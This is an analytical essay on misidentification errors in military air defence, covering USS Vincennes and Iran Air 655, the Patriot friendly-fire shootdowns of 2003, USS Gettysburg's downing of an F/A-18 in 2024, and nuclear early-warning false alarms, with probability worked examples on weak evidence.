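Rogers had noticed that airliners usually flew exactly along the middle of their corridor, and Flight 655 was three or four miles to one side. It was still well inside the corridor, which was 20 miles wide. But the air adviser's screen showed the corridor as a single line, slightly out of place, so someone who looked only at the symbol and the line could reasonably have thought the aircraft was off its route.

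The aircraft's silence after the radio warnings was weaker evidence than it seemed. The task force's briefing had told ships that neither Iranians nor commercial aircraft would answer on the military distress frequency. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the international distress frequency either, because he was busy with take-off, the climb and air traffic control. Even if he was listening, he might not have known the warnings were for him, because they didn't clearly identify which aircraft the ship was calling.

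One officer did notice the slow climb. He jumped up and told Rogers and the air adviser "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. According to Crowe, nobody else in the room challenged the F-14 identification.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had independent evidence. Two of her crew recalled identifying the aircraft as an airliner and telling their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Her captain saw that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, partly because of how far from Sides it would pass and what an F-14 could do against ships. The second reason suggests that he had not ruled out an F-14. According to Cox, however, he concluded that it was an airliner but did not share this judgement with Vincennes, because he assumed that Aegis gave her crew a better picture.

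### The reports of descent

The altitudes Rogers heard over the voice circuit were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, when the information coordinator began reporting that it was descending. The coordinator called out updates whenever there was a gap on the circuit, because he feared the senior officers were forgetting the aircraft while they fought the gunboats. By the end he was reportedly yelling. The air adviser passed the descent on to Rogers as fact, although his own console would have shown the altitude increasing. He later explained that he had trusted men he had worked with and "had no reason to doubt them".

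Three other men supported the coordinator's account, but Crowe noted that they may not have concluded this independently. One operator who reported hearing about the descent had no altitude reading on his console. Four people who heard the same voice on the same circuit could easily agree without any of them checking the altitude.

Their later testimony has a similar problem. Several men remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet, but at distances ranging from six to about 15 miles. An aircraft in a steep dive could not have been at the same altitude at all those distances. In one man's case, Fogarty found that 7,800 feet was the altitude of the wreckage 33 seconds after the first missile hit. The man had apparently remembered a correct number but attached it to the wrong moment. The ship's report of the engagement also gave 7,800 feet, so some of the others may have picked up the figure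 afterwards.

Accounts also differ on how long Rogers had been hearing about a descent. Crowe put the first report 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, whereas Crist described the air adviser giving such reports during the last minute and 40 seconds. The coordinator himself recalled no change in altitude until the aircraft was 11 miles away. At its recorded speed, the aircraft would have reached that point a few seconds after Rogers turned the key. But Rogers and the air adviser both remembered hearing about the descent beforehand, and the coordinator may have misremembered the distance, just as his colleagues may have misremembered altitudes.

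The next table compares the main signals.

| Signal | Source | How it reached Rogers | How conspicuous it was | How far it should have moved his judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military code 1100 | One reading, probably from an aircraft at the airport | Spoken reports | High: an announcement to all stations | Hardly at all |
| "F-14" label | That reading and an earlier disputed report | Large screen and speech | High, and it stayed on display | No further than the evidence behind it |
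| Civilian code 6760 | Main system, throughout the flight | He heard that the code was military | Low: digits on operators' displays | Moderately, towards an airliner |
| Recorded climb | Radar and the aircraft's transponder | Correct spoken altitudes until about 15 miles | Low: absent from the large screens | Substantially, towards an airliner |
| Reports of descent | Information coordinator | Voice circuit and air adviser | Very high: frequent, and finally shouted | A lot if true, but console data contradicted them |
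| "Possible COMAIR" | Officer who noticed the climb | Directly, in person | High but brief | Enough to justify checking the altitude |
| No answer to warnings | Two distress frequencies | Spoken reports | High | Slightly, towards an attacker |

### Did a reused track number cause the mistake?

Vincennes gave the Airbus the track number 4474, while Sides gave it 4131. Aegis matched both numbers to the same aircraft, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. A few minutes later, 4474 appeared again on the shared data network, this time for a friendly military aircraft more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman.

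Cox presents this as the explanation for the reports of descent. In his account, Rogers asked about 4474 and somebody answered that it was descending at 450 knots. The answer was true, but it described an American jet descending toward a carrier. If Cox is right, the reports could have arisen without anyone misreading or distorting the data.

The investigation did not establish this. Fogarty found that two aircraft never shared the number 4131 during the engagement and concluded that the data network had not mixed up the tracks. His finding rules out a computer mix-up over 4131, but a person could still have asked for the old number. The tapes can't show whether anyone did, because they did not record which track Rogers or the air adviser had selected.

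Some details favour Cox's account. One operator selected the new 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when its speed was 448 knots, close to the 445 knots the ship later reported for its target. Flight 655 was flying at about 380. Other details count against his account. The jet was at 11,900 feet when the operator selected it, well above the 7,800 feet the crew remembered. Aegis dropped the new 4474 forty seconds later, and Crowe believed the descent reports began after that. The exchange Cox describes also does not appear in Fogarty's timeline.

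Fogarty also suggested that the information coordinator may have called out only the decreasing distance to the aircraft, which listeners mistook for its altitude, or that he may have mixed up the two numbers on his display. A wrong track number could explain some of the confusion about speed, but there isn't enough evidence that it caused the descent reports.

### Were the errors critical?

Crowe accepted that the crew had made mistakes but did not think the mistakes had decided the outcome. He argued that without the F-14 identification, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. An attacker could use a civilian code, follow an air corridor or approach at any altitude. The aircraft had come from an airfield used by fighters, was flying towards a ship in battle and did not answer warnings. Rogers also had very little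 time, and task force orders warned that a suicide attack would most likely come from a craft that appeared to be behaving normally.

Crist agreed that Rogers had made the correct decision on the information he had, but thought the last report, of a rapid descent directly towards the ship, "may have been pivotal". Fogarty also cleared Rogers of blame, but concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the information from his combat system.

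Crowe considered the errors mostly one at a time, which can hide their combined effect. Suppose Rogers would have fired if the odds of an attack were at least 1 to 3. Suppose also that the correct information put the odds at 1 to 10, and that the F-14 identification and the report of descent each multiplied them by five. Together, the errors would raise the odds to 2.5 to 1. With only one error, the odds would be 1 to 2 and he would still fire, but with neither he would hold fire. Neither error looks critical when examined alone, although Rogers would not have fired without at least one of them. The numbers are invented, so the example doesn't prove that Rogers would have held fire, but it shows a gap in Crowe's argument.

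The warning about suicide attacks is a better argument for Crowe's conclusion. If crews must expect an attacker to look exactly like an airliner, neither a civilian code nor a steady climb can show that an aircraft is harmless. But this reasoning applies to any airliner that flew over the ship, and at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single air traffic control centre in the region in one week that July. The crew would have to rely on the rarity of such attacks as a reason not to fire, which offers little protection if they have already assumed that the aircraft is hostile.

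Crowe also held that Aegis had worked as designed. Its sensor data was accurate, and nobody had ever claimed that it could identify types of aircraft. But when he and the Secretary of Defense visited a replica of the system, it seemed to their "inexperienced eyes" that the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from other data. He recommended putting the vital data on the large screens and exploring how they could show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude there and to find a way to make the IFF range gate follow the selected aircraft. Aegis may well have met its specification, but these recommendations imply that the specification left out things the crew needed.

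### Expectation and stress

Because the testimony differed so much from the tapes, Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for advice. They suggested that the explanation was scenario fulfilment, in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously rejects or distorts information that doesn't fit it. In their view, the information coordinator accepted the F-14 report and then altered later data to match. He also thought the anti-air warfare coordinator was weak and began to take the lead, which gave his reports more influence.

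The crew had several reasons to expect an attack. F-14s had moved to Bandar Abbas on 25 June, intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend, and they all knew what had happened to USS Stark. An Iranian patrol aircraft to the west had also turned towards the ship, as if to guide an attacker, although its crew had earlier replied to a warning and promised to keep clear.

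American crews in the Gulf also had little experience of challenging airliners. Of 150 radio challenges in the month before the incident, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones. These challenges were not representative of air traffic over the Gulf, because crews mostly challenged aircraft that already worried them. But an operator who knew only these cases would naturally have expected any aircraft his ship challenged to be military.

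Scenario fulfilment fits the coordinator's refusal to change his mind after the second IFF query, and it could explain why "possible COMAIR" had so little effect. It is a weaker explanation for the mistaken reports of a descent, because almost any mistake that matches a person's expectations could count as scenario fulfilment, including a simple misreading of the display. The doctors also arrived after the formal hearing had closed, and Crist wrote only that the concept could apply. Stress probably made all of these errors more likely, but we can't use it to determine which one occurred.

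### The captain's decisions before the flight

Cox reports that other Navy officers, including captains on the scene, thought Rogers had got himself into trouble through his aggressiveness. Rogers had repeatedly asked for a more active role. That morning he moved Vincennes 50 miles from her assigned station until the destroyer squadron commander countermanded the move. He turned back at full speed after gunboats fired near his helicopter, and then entered Iranian waters. The admiral who authorised him to open fire didn't know where the ship was.

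These decisions help to explain why the captain was busy with gunboats, directly beneath an air route, when he had to judge an aircraft within minutes, but they cannot explain why anyone saw a military code or reported a descent. Fogarty accepted that the ships had responded to hostile fire and closing boats, and found no negligence.

Rogers had also changed how the crew shared the work. According to Fogarty, the new arrangement left the anti-air warfare coordinator largely a console operator, while the air adviser's radio duties made it harder for him to assess the aircraft himself. The coordinator was struggling even with the console, so he was poorly placed to check anyone else's altitude reports. In the last two minutes, he repeatedly pressed "Engage" or "Assign" while the system was prompting him to select a weapon, and he found the right button only after Rogers had turned the key.

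### How the Navy bought its software

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that such accidents can have causes years earlier, in how armed forces buy software. Military software projects usually follow a "waterfall" model, in which contractors specify, design, build and test a system in sequence. Users mostly comment at the end, when major changes are expensive. Ding argues that this leads to confusing displays, leaves some hazards undiscovered and makes known hazards hard to fix. Vincennes is one of four cases he uses as evidence.

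Software is usually said to fail when it does not meet its requirements, and by that definition Aegis did not fail. Ding's broader definition includes software that passes every technical test but does not meet its users' needs. The missing altitude, the range gate and the anti-air warfare coordinator's trouble with the buttons all fit this definition. So does the problem Fogarty saw in the Navy's tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. He thought they were designed mainly for the open ocean, where there is more time and less civilian traffic.

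Showing that the waterfall model caused these design flaws would require evidence that operators had noticed them, or would have if somebody had asked early enough. Crowe's visit to the replica suggests that the display problem was easy to see, but by then he knew what to look for. Ding himself accepts that operators can't anticipate every situation. A panel of sailors preparing for war in the open ocean might never have asked for altitude on the large screens, because a distant fighter would have been a threat whether it was climbing or diving.

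### How much salience explains

The large screens are the best evidence for the salience explanation. They displayed "F-14" where every senior officer could see it, but they didn't display altitude, which Fogarty considered one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. The spoken reports also fit the explanation, because the information coordinator's repeated statements that the aircraft was descending made the claim harder to ignore without giving his listeners any new reason to believe it.

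The wrong identification spread through people, who announced the code, attached the label and reported the descent. Aegis had programmed alerts for approaching aircraft, including one for distances of 15 to 30 miles, but none went off during the engagement. The officer who jumped up to suggest an airliner was also hard to miss, yet his warning changed nothing. Expectation therefore explains what the crew believed better than conspicuousness alone.

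The air adviser's mistake looks more like deference, though to colleagues rather than a machine. The adviser followed trusted shipmates without checking a computer that was right, much as students in the flight simulator experiments followed a computer's wrong directives without checking reliable gauges.

Salience therefore explains how the error spread better than how it began. A large screen showing altitude would probably have helped Rogers, because his console was focused on the gunboats and he had no other quick way to see the climb. The Navy later studied this problem in its research on decision-support displays. A large screen might have helped the air adviser less, because his console already showed the correct altitude.

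## Air-defence errors when identification data is missing: Patriot in 2003 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

The crew of USS Vincennes acted on a military code that the airliner had never sent, but other crews have fired on friendly aircraft partly because an expected code did not appear. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado whose identification equipment had probably lost power. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The ship's own identification equipment was faulty, and the sailors on watch didn't know it.

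### What a missing reply is worth

When a combat system classifies an object as a missile, it displays a symbol and the crew has a drill to follow. No such symbol appears if a friendly aircraft's reply to an IFF query does not arrive. The screen looks the same whether the aircraft is hostile, its transponder has failed or the ship's receiver has failed. A broken data link has a similar effect. Friendly aircraft use the link to report their positions, and without those reports they appear on the radar as unidentified objects.

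Air-defence crews have usually treated missing identification data as a sign of an enemy. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989) explained that aircraft had long had to prove themselves friendly, and that crews would almost certainly judge an aircraft hostile if it failed to do so. In a 1991 training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues, the Navy warned sailors that their IFF equipment might well be malfunctioning and advised them to send aircraft to investigate. If there was no time for that, they had to assume the contact was an enemy.

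A hostile missile will never send the right reply, so silence is some evidence of a missile. The strength of that evidence depends on how often friendly aircraft also appear silent. Suppose a working system displays replies from 98% of friendly aircraft. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a hostile missile as from a friendly aircraft, a likelihood ratio of 50. If the receiver is dead, every contact appears silent, so the ratio is 1 and silence is not evidence either way.

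The next table applies Bayes' rule to a contact that had odds of 1 to 10 of being hostile before the query.

| State of the IFF system | Friendly aircraft showing no reply | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability that the contact is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly working | 2% | 50 | 83% |
| 10% chance that it is dead | 12% | 8.5 | 46% |
| Fails half the time | 51% | 2 | 16% |
| Certainly dead | 100% | 1 | 9% |

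A 10% chance of a fault lowers the probability that a silent aircraft is hostile from 83% to 46%. However good the equipment is when it works, at least 10% of friendly aircraft will show no reply, so silence can never be more than 10 times as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one. Repeating the query hardly helps, because a receiver that has failed will miss the second reply too. With the same 10% chance of a fault, a second silence raises the probability only to 50%.

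Querying an aircraft that the crew already knows is friendly would be more useful. If it doesn't reply either, the fault is probably in the crew's own equipment. But this check can't reveal a failed transponder in the aircraft they are trying to identify, and someone must already suspect a fault to try it. A crew that hasn't heard about the fault will use the top row of the table when one of the lower rows applies.

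### How Patriot decides to fire

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires at aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it picks out and ranks threats but fires only when an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years when he described in *Patriot Wars* how its automatic mode came into use. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the logic for the mode came from Safeguard, a system that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A commander facing nuclear attack would accept a high risk of error, but Patriot works lower down, in airspace where friendly aircraft also fly and where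 it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable for use against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the mode.

The Army changed its view of automatic engagement because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to work through every step of an engagement. Crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and Hawley thinks the Army came out of the war far too confident in that mode. His objections, set out in an unpublished 1992 paper, had no effect. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

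### The British Tornado

On 22 March 2003 a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards the battery. Such missiles home in on radar transmissions, so the crew had reason to think they were the target. According to an accident summary by the UK Ministry of Defence, the crew sent an IFF query and got no response. The object met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew fired. The object was a Royal Air Force Tornado, and both men aboard died.

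The British inquiry found that the battery had followed its rules for self-defence. In a statement to Parliament, the minister Ivor Caplin (2004) listed contributory factors including the failure of the Tornado's IFF, the wide criteria that Patriot's software used to identify anti-radiation missiles, and rules of engagement that were not robust enough. The first two were much more dangerous together, because an ordinary aircraft could meet the missile criteria and its IFF reply was then its main protection.

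Neither crew had any sign that this protection had failed. FlightGlobal reported that investigators suspected a power failure in the Tornado's IFF equipment, which had appeared to its crew to be working normally. The Patriot crew saw only that the aircraft had not replied to their query.

It is less clear what else the Patriot crew could have checked. FlightGlobal also reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode" and linked this to its communications equipment. The phrase probably means that the battery was cut off from its usual headquarters, not that it was firing automatically. If so, the crew couldn't easily ask whether a friendly aircraft was nearby. Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator approved an engagement against a wrongly identified track. This fits the British account of the crew launching the missile.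 Human approval did little good if the operator, like the system, had only the symbol and the lack of an identification reply to go on.

### The US Navy F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired again. According to Hawley, batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so Patriot could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

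Patriot then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, it switched on its seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and hit it, killing the pilot.

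Missing replies don't explain this accident very well. The track didn't come from an aircraft, so a working transponder in the F/A-18 might have made no difference. The officer needed a reminder that "ready" now meant "fire", which he either didn't know or forgot under pressure. Putting the launchers on standby was supposed to add a human decision, but the order that carried out that decision sounded like a routine preparation. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight, and doubted that the launch crew ever knew for certain that it had fired at an aircraft.

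Data from another sensor could have exposed the false track, since interference with one radar would be unlikely to produce the same false missile on a different kind of sensor. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and, according to SpaceNews, found that Patriot had too much autonomy, that combat identification systems performed poorly, and that crews could not combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

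The Air Force controlled Patriot's operations, and after the F/A-18 shootdown it forbade batteries to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley argues that this made Patriot practically useless for the rest of the war, because a ballistic missile would often hit before permission arrived. No more missiles came, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested.

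### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

Coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties during the campaign. According to Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system*, the Defense Science Board counted nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot protected, and Patriot engaged all nine. That is about 4,600 friendly sorties for every missile.

Suppose, for simplicity, that Patriot observed each sortie once, correctly classified all nine missiles, and mistook a small share of the sorties for missiles.

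| Sorties mistaken for a missile | False missile alerts | Share of missile alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 69% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 82% |

The last row matches the two shootdowns. Even if a system treats 99.995% of friendly flights correctly, two of its 11 engagements can be against friendly aircraft.

Patriot's real error rate could have been quite different. Many sorties never came near a battery, while others passed several. The count also includes only mistakes that ended in a launch, not false tracks that crews recognised in time. In at least one other mistake, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot system wrongly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. Because interference caused the false track in the F/A-18 case, radar operating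 hours might predict such errors better than the number of sorties.

The 82% figure also combines two kinds of alert. Hawley counts two friendly-fire incidents among 11 ballistic missile engagements, but he also says that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. If we separate the two kinds, nine of the ten engagements against supposed ballistic missiles were correct, and the only one against a supposed anti-radiation missile was wrong. One case is too few to estimate a rate, but Patriot's success against ballistic missiles gave crews little reason to trust the anti-radiation missile symbol, which depended on different criteria.

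### Hawley's account of the crews

In 2004, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked how crews could become vigilant at the right moment, after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question reached the Army Research Laboratory, which asked Hawley to help investigate. He was not surprised by the shootdowns.

Hawley blames much of what happened on training. After 1991 the Army reduced crews' training and experience. It taught them fixed drills and concentrated on certifying them for duty, so a crew could carry out the steps of an engagement without being able to judge whether Patriot's classification was plausible. He argues that any automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, because nobody can tell when to overrule it.

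The Army responded to the shootdowns by increasing oversight of decisions to fire and teaching crews to question Patriot's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer, that operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

Hawley had warned the Army about these problems and then helped to investigate them, so he is very well informed but hardly neutral. Better training might have taught the crew that fired on the Tornado how wide the missile criteria were, but it would not have told them that the aircraft's transponder had failed. Hawley himself is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise such systems, because people are bad at watching for rare failures. He does not want to abolish the automatic mode, though. Operators who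 insisted on approving every shot could be overwhelmed in an attack by many ballistic missiles at once.

### Army and Navy practice

Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, which has a very similar level of automation.

| Who decides to fire | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| The system selects threats and a person fires | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" |
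| The system fires unless a person stops it | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" |

The services used these options differently. The Army preferred the automatic mode for its speed, and its crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. The Navy taught its Aegis crews that the equipment could fail, and several officers and sailors on each ship take part in identifying a track. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's rules and training can make its crews more inclined to trust either the machine or themselves.

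That description seems right, but it doesn't establish which approach is safer. Patriot crews in 2003 were preparing for ballistic missiles, which leave much less time for discussion than most aircraft do. Kahn and colleagues give no accident rates for the two systems, and their main Navy example is Vincennes, whose crew overlooked correct data from Aegis. In December 2024, a month after they published the comparison, a Navy crew made a mistake much closer to the one they had attributed to the Army.

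### What Gettysburg's crew did not know

Gettysburg was the air-defence command ship for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts, which were fighting the Houthis, the Iranian-backed group that controls much of Yemen. The Navy released a redacted investigation into the shootdown in December 2025.

The ship's identification equipment had been failing for weeks. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, sailors told investigators that the IFF display sometimes showed out-of-date signals, left out replies in one of the military modes, or failed to match its data with the network that combines ships' radar tracks. Link 16, the data link between ships and aircraft, was also unreliable. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that it went down for about three hours on the evening of the shootdown. In Task & Purpose's *Navy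 cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, explained that because both IFF and the system by which friendly aircraft report their positions were defective, the ship was not tracking those aircraft properly and might misidentify them.

Intermittent faults like these can be more misleading than a complete breakdown. Somebody would probably notice if every reply vanished, but when some aircraft reply normally, an operator has a reason to believe that the one with no reply is different.

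The crew in the combat information centre changed over while the aircraft were returning to the carrier. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new watch did not know that IFF was malfunctioning. Other sailors on the ship clearly knew about the faults, since they later described them to investigators, but the watch had to interpret a missing reply without that knowledge. Investigators referred to an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

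The crew also misjudged how likely a contact was to be friendly. Gettysburg had not taken part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that watch members did not understand when the aircraft would leave or return. The Houthis counterattacked sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned more jets to defend the ships. Observers on Gettysburg came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed, which would make every remaining contact suspect even without an IFF query.

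Missiles were also a real possibility. A US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. An aircraft returning to a carrier flies towards it, as a missile aimed at the carrier would, so the direction of flight was poor evidence of which it was.

Gettysburg's helicopter was landing, and TWZ reports that the crew had to reduce the coverage of the ship's main air-search radar until shortly before the ship fired. A radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble with its radar. Gaps in radar coverage can mean that operators first see a track late and have less of its flight to judge it by.

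Gettysburg's screens showed the jets as "unknown". That label was accurate, unlike the "F-14" label on Vincennes, and was not in itself grounds for an attack. The crew itself concluded that the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles. A conspicuous but false label therefore cannot fully explain the error. "Unknown, IFF faulty" would have been just as accurate and would have given the crew a reason to distrust the lack of IFF replies.

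### "Stop shooting at us"

Gettysburg fired two missiles between 23:25 and 23:26 GMT on 21 December (22 December in the Red Sea). The crew of the first F/A-18 watched the launch and assumed that the missile was chasing a drone. Then it turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit and survived. The pilot of the second jet accelerated with his afterburners, and the other missile passed a plane-length or two behind him. Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

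People elsewhere in the group saw the mistake almost at once. Air Force Times reports that at 23:25 the group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the crew had identified as a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. According to TWZ, there was confusion about what the ship was shooting at, and calls to cease fire were unheard or ignored.

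An immediate order might have prevented the second launch. Most of the five-minute delay came too late to affect either missile, but during that time nobody ordered Gettysburg not to fire again. The warning was very conspicuous and came from people who knew they were friendly, so the delay is hard to blame on a weak signal. But listeners could not tell from it which track had been misidentified or who should act, and commanders were still expecting more Houthi missiles.

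### Command, training and equipment

The investigation put most of the blame on the ship's captain. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), the investigation judged his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him. It also found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him recover. The Navy relieved him of command about a month after the shootdown.

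The public summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites poor cohesion in the group, too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The Aviationist reports that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a ten-day group exercise to two days.

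In a passage quoted by TWZ, investigators list the poor condition of the IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances, alongside the crew's lack of proficiency. They thought the captain could have understood and reduced both problems. Breaking Defense reports that they also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The summary does not mention the faulty equipment, and The Aviationist's statement that no mechanical failures contributed is hard to reconcile with the investigators' account.

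These findings are compatible. A missing reply from a faulty system is weak evidence, but a crew can discount it only if they have been told that the system is faulty. The ship's officers were responsible for passing on that information, and the watch was responsible for questioning the missing reply. Investigators found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. Since a cruise missile could kill many people on a carrier, even a modest probability of an attack might justify firing without checking, but only if there was no time for a radio call.

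Blaming the captain also leaves out how long the fault had existed and how widespread it was. According to Business Insider, the Navy had found "significant degradation" in Gettysburg's core data-sharing system early in the deployment, about three months before the ships entered the Red Sea. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board", not just cruisers. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess the accumulated risk from the group's equipment and lack of proficiency. He thought an accurate assessment would have led people to question more.

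The Navy says that it has since spent more than $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives. In December 2025 officials described the software repairs as still under way. The repairs should reduce the number of missing replies from friendly aircraft. Crews will then have better reason to treat a missing reply as evidence that an aircraft is not friendly, and may be less prepared for the next fault. Some designs address this by displaying whether each sensor is working properly.

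### Other incidents

In February 2024 the crew of the German frigate Hessen mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Red Sea. Business Insider reports that an unrelated malfunction in the ship's radar kept the missiles from reaching the drone.

The US Air Force lost three F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026. The losses can be evidence about identification only if investigators establish what brought the aircraft down and what any air-defence crew involved could see.

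Officials suspected the reverse error at Tower 22, an American base in Jordan where a drone killed three soldiers in January 2024. An American drone was due back at about the same time, and the base's defenders may have mistaken the attacking drone for it. If so, they were misled by expecting a friendly aircraft, much as Gettysburg's crew was misled by believing that all friendly aircraft had landed. A crew that learns to hold fire when it is unsure of an aircraft's identity will shoot down fewer friendly aircraft but will sometimes let an attacker through.

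## False alarms in nuclear early warning

No country has ever been attacked with nuclear missiles, so every warning of such an attack has been false. Officers who receive these warnings still have to treat the next one as possibly real. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may take only a few minutes.

### How missile warning works

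Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described the American system to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch, and ground radars should pick up the missile some minutes later. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado, assesses the data and sends the results to three other command posts. In 1980 these were the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, a back-up centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers.

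When the data looks threatening or ambiguous, duty officers at the four posts hold a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thinks a threat is possible, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would add the president, but nobody had called one by the time Hart and Goldwater reported.

Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine display conferences. They held another 147, nearly two a week, about detections that might have threatened North America. Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980. None of these events was an attack, so the alerts had a predictive value of zero, and nobody could measure the system's hit rate except in tests.

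The main protection against a false warning is dual phenomenology, a rule that requires confirmation from sensors that rely on different physical effects. In 1960, echoes from the moon caused a radar in Greenland to report a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. In 1983, sunlight on clouds misled a Soviet satellite. A satellite would have detected no rocket flame in the first case, and a radar would have found no missile to track in the second. When errors are independent in this way, the likelihood ratios multiply. In the earlier example, this raised the probability of a threat from 9% to 91%.

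Officers take some precautions before a missile warning is confirmed. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained why to President Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (1980). Strategic Air Command had kept some armed bombers in the air in the 1950s and 1960s, but by 1980 it kept them on the ground, so it had to raise their alert status on any missile warning, however unlikely the warning was to be real. Responding to a false alarm wasted some fuel, but failing to respond to a real attack could have left the bombers to be destroyed on the runway.

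### Test data at NORAD, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display, and the warning also appeared at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979), military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded Brzezinski an explanation from Defense Secretary Harold Brown. Brown wrote that the display had shown more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. The National Security Archive puts the total on the screens at 1,400. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses that operators saw the pattern of an all-out attack, as the designers of a test scenario would have wanted.

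Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed contradictions, because they also received some data directly from the sensors. The satellites were working normally but had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles. Brown told Carter that the officers had conclusively identified the warning as false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to make its assessment, although the test data lasted only three. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, but this contradicts the other accounts, and the headline probably omits the word "no" by mistake.

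By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war had taken off without the president. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) states that bomber and missile forces also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had increased their alert. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event, which favours his version, but he also wanted to reassure people and ended with points to stress to Congress, the press and allies.

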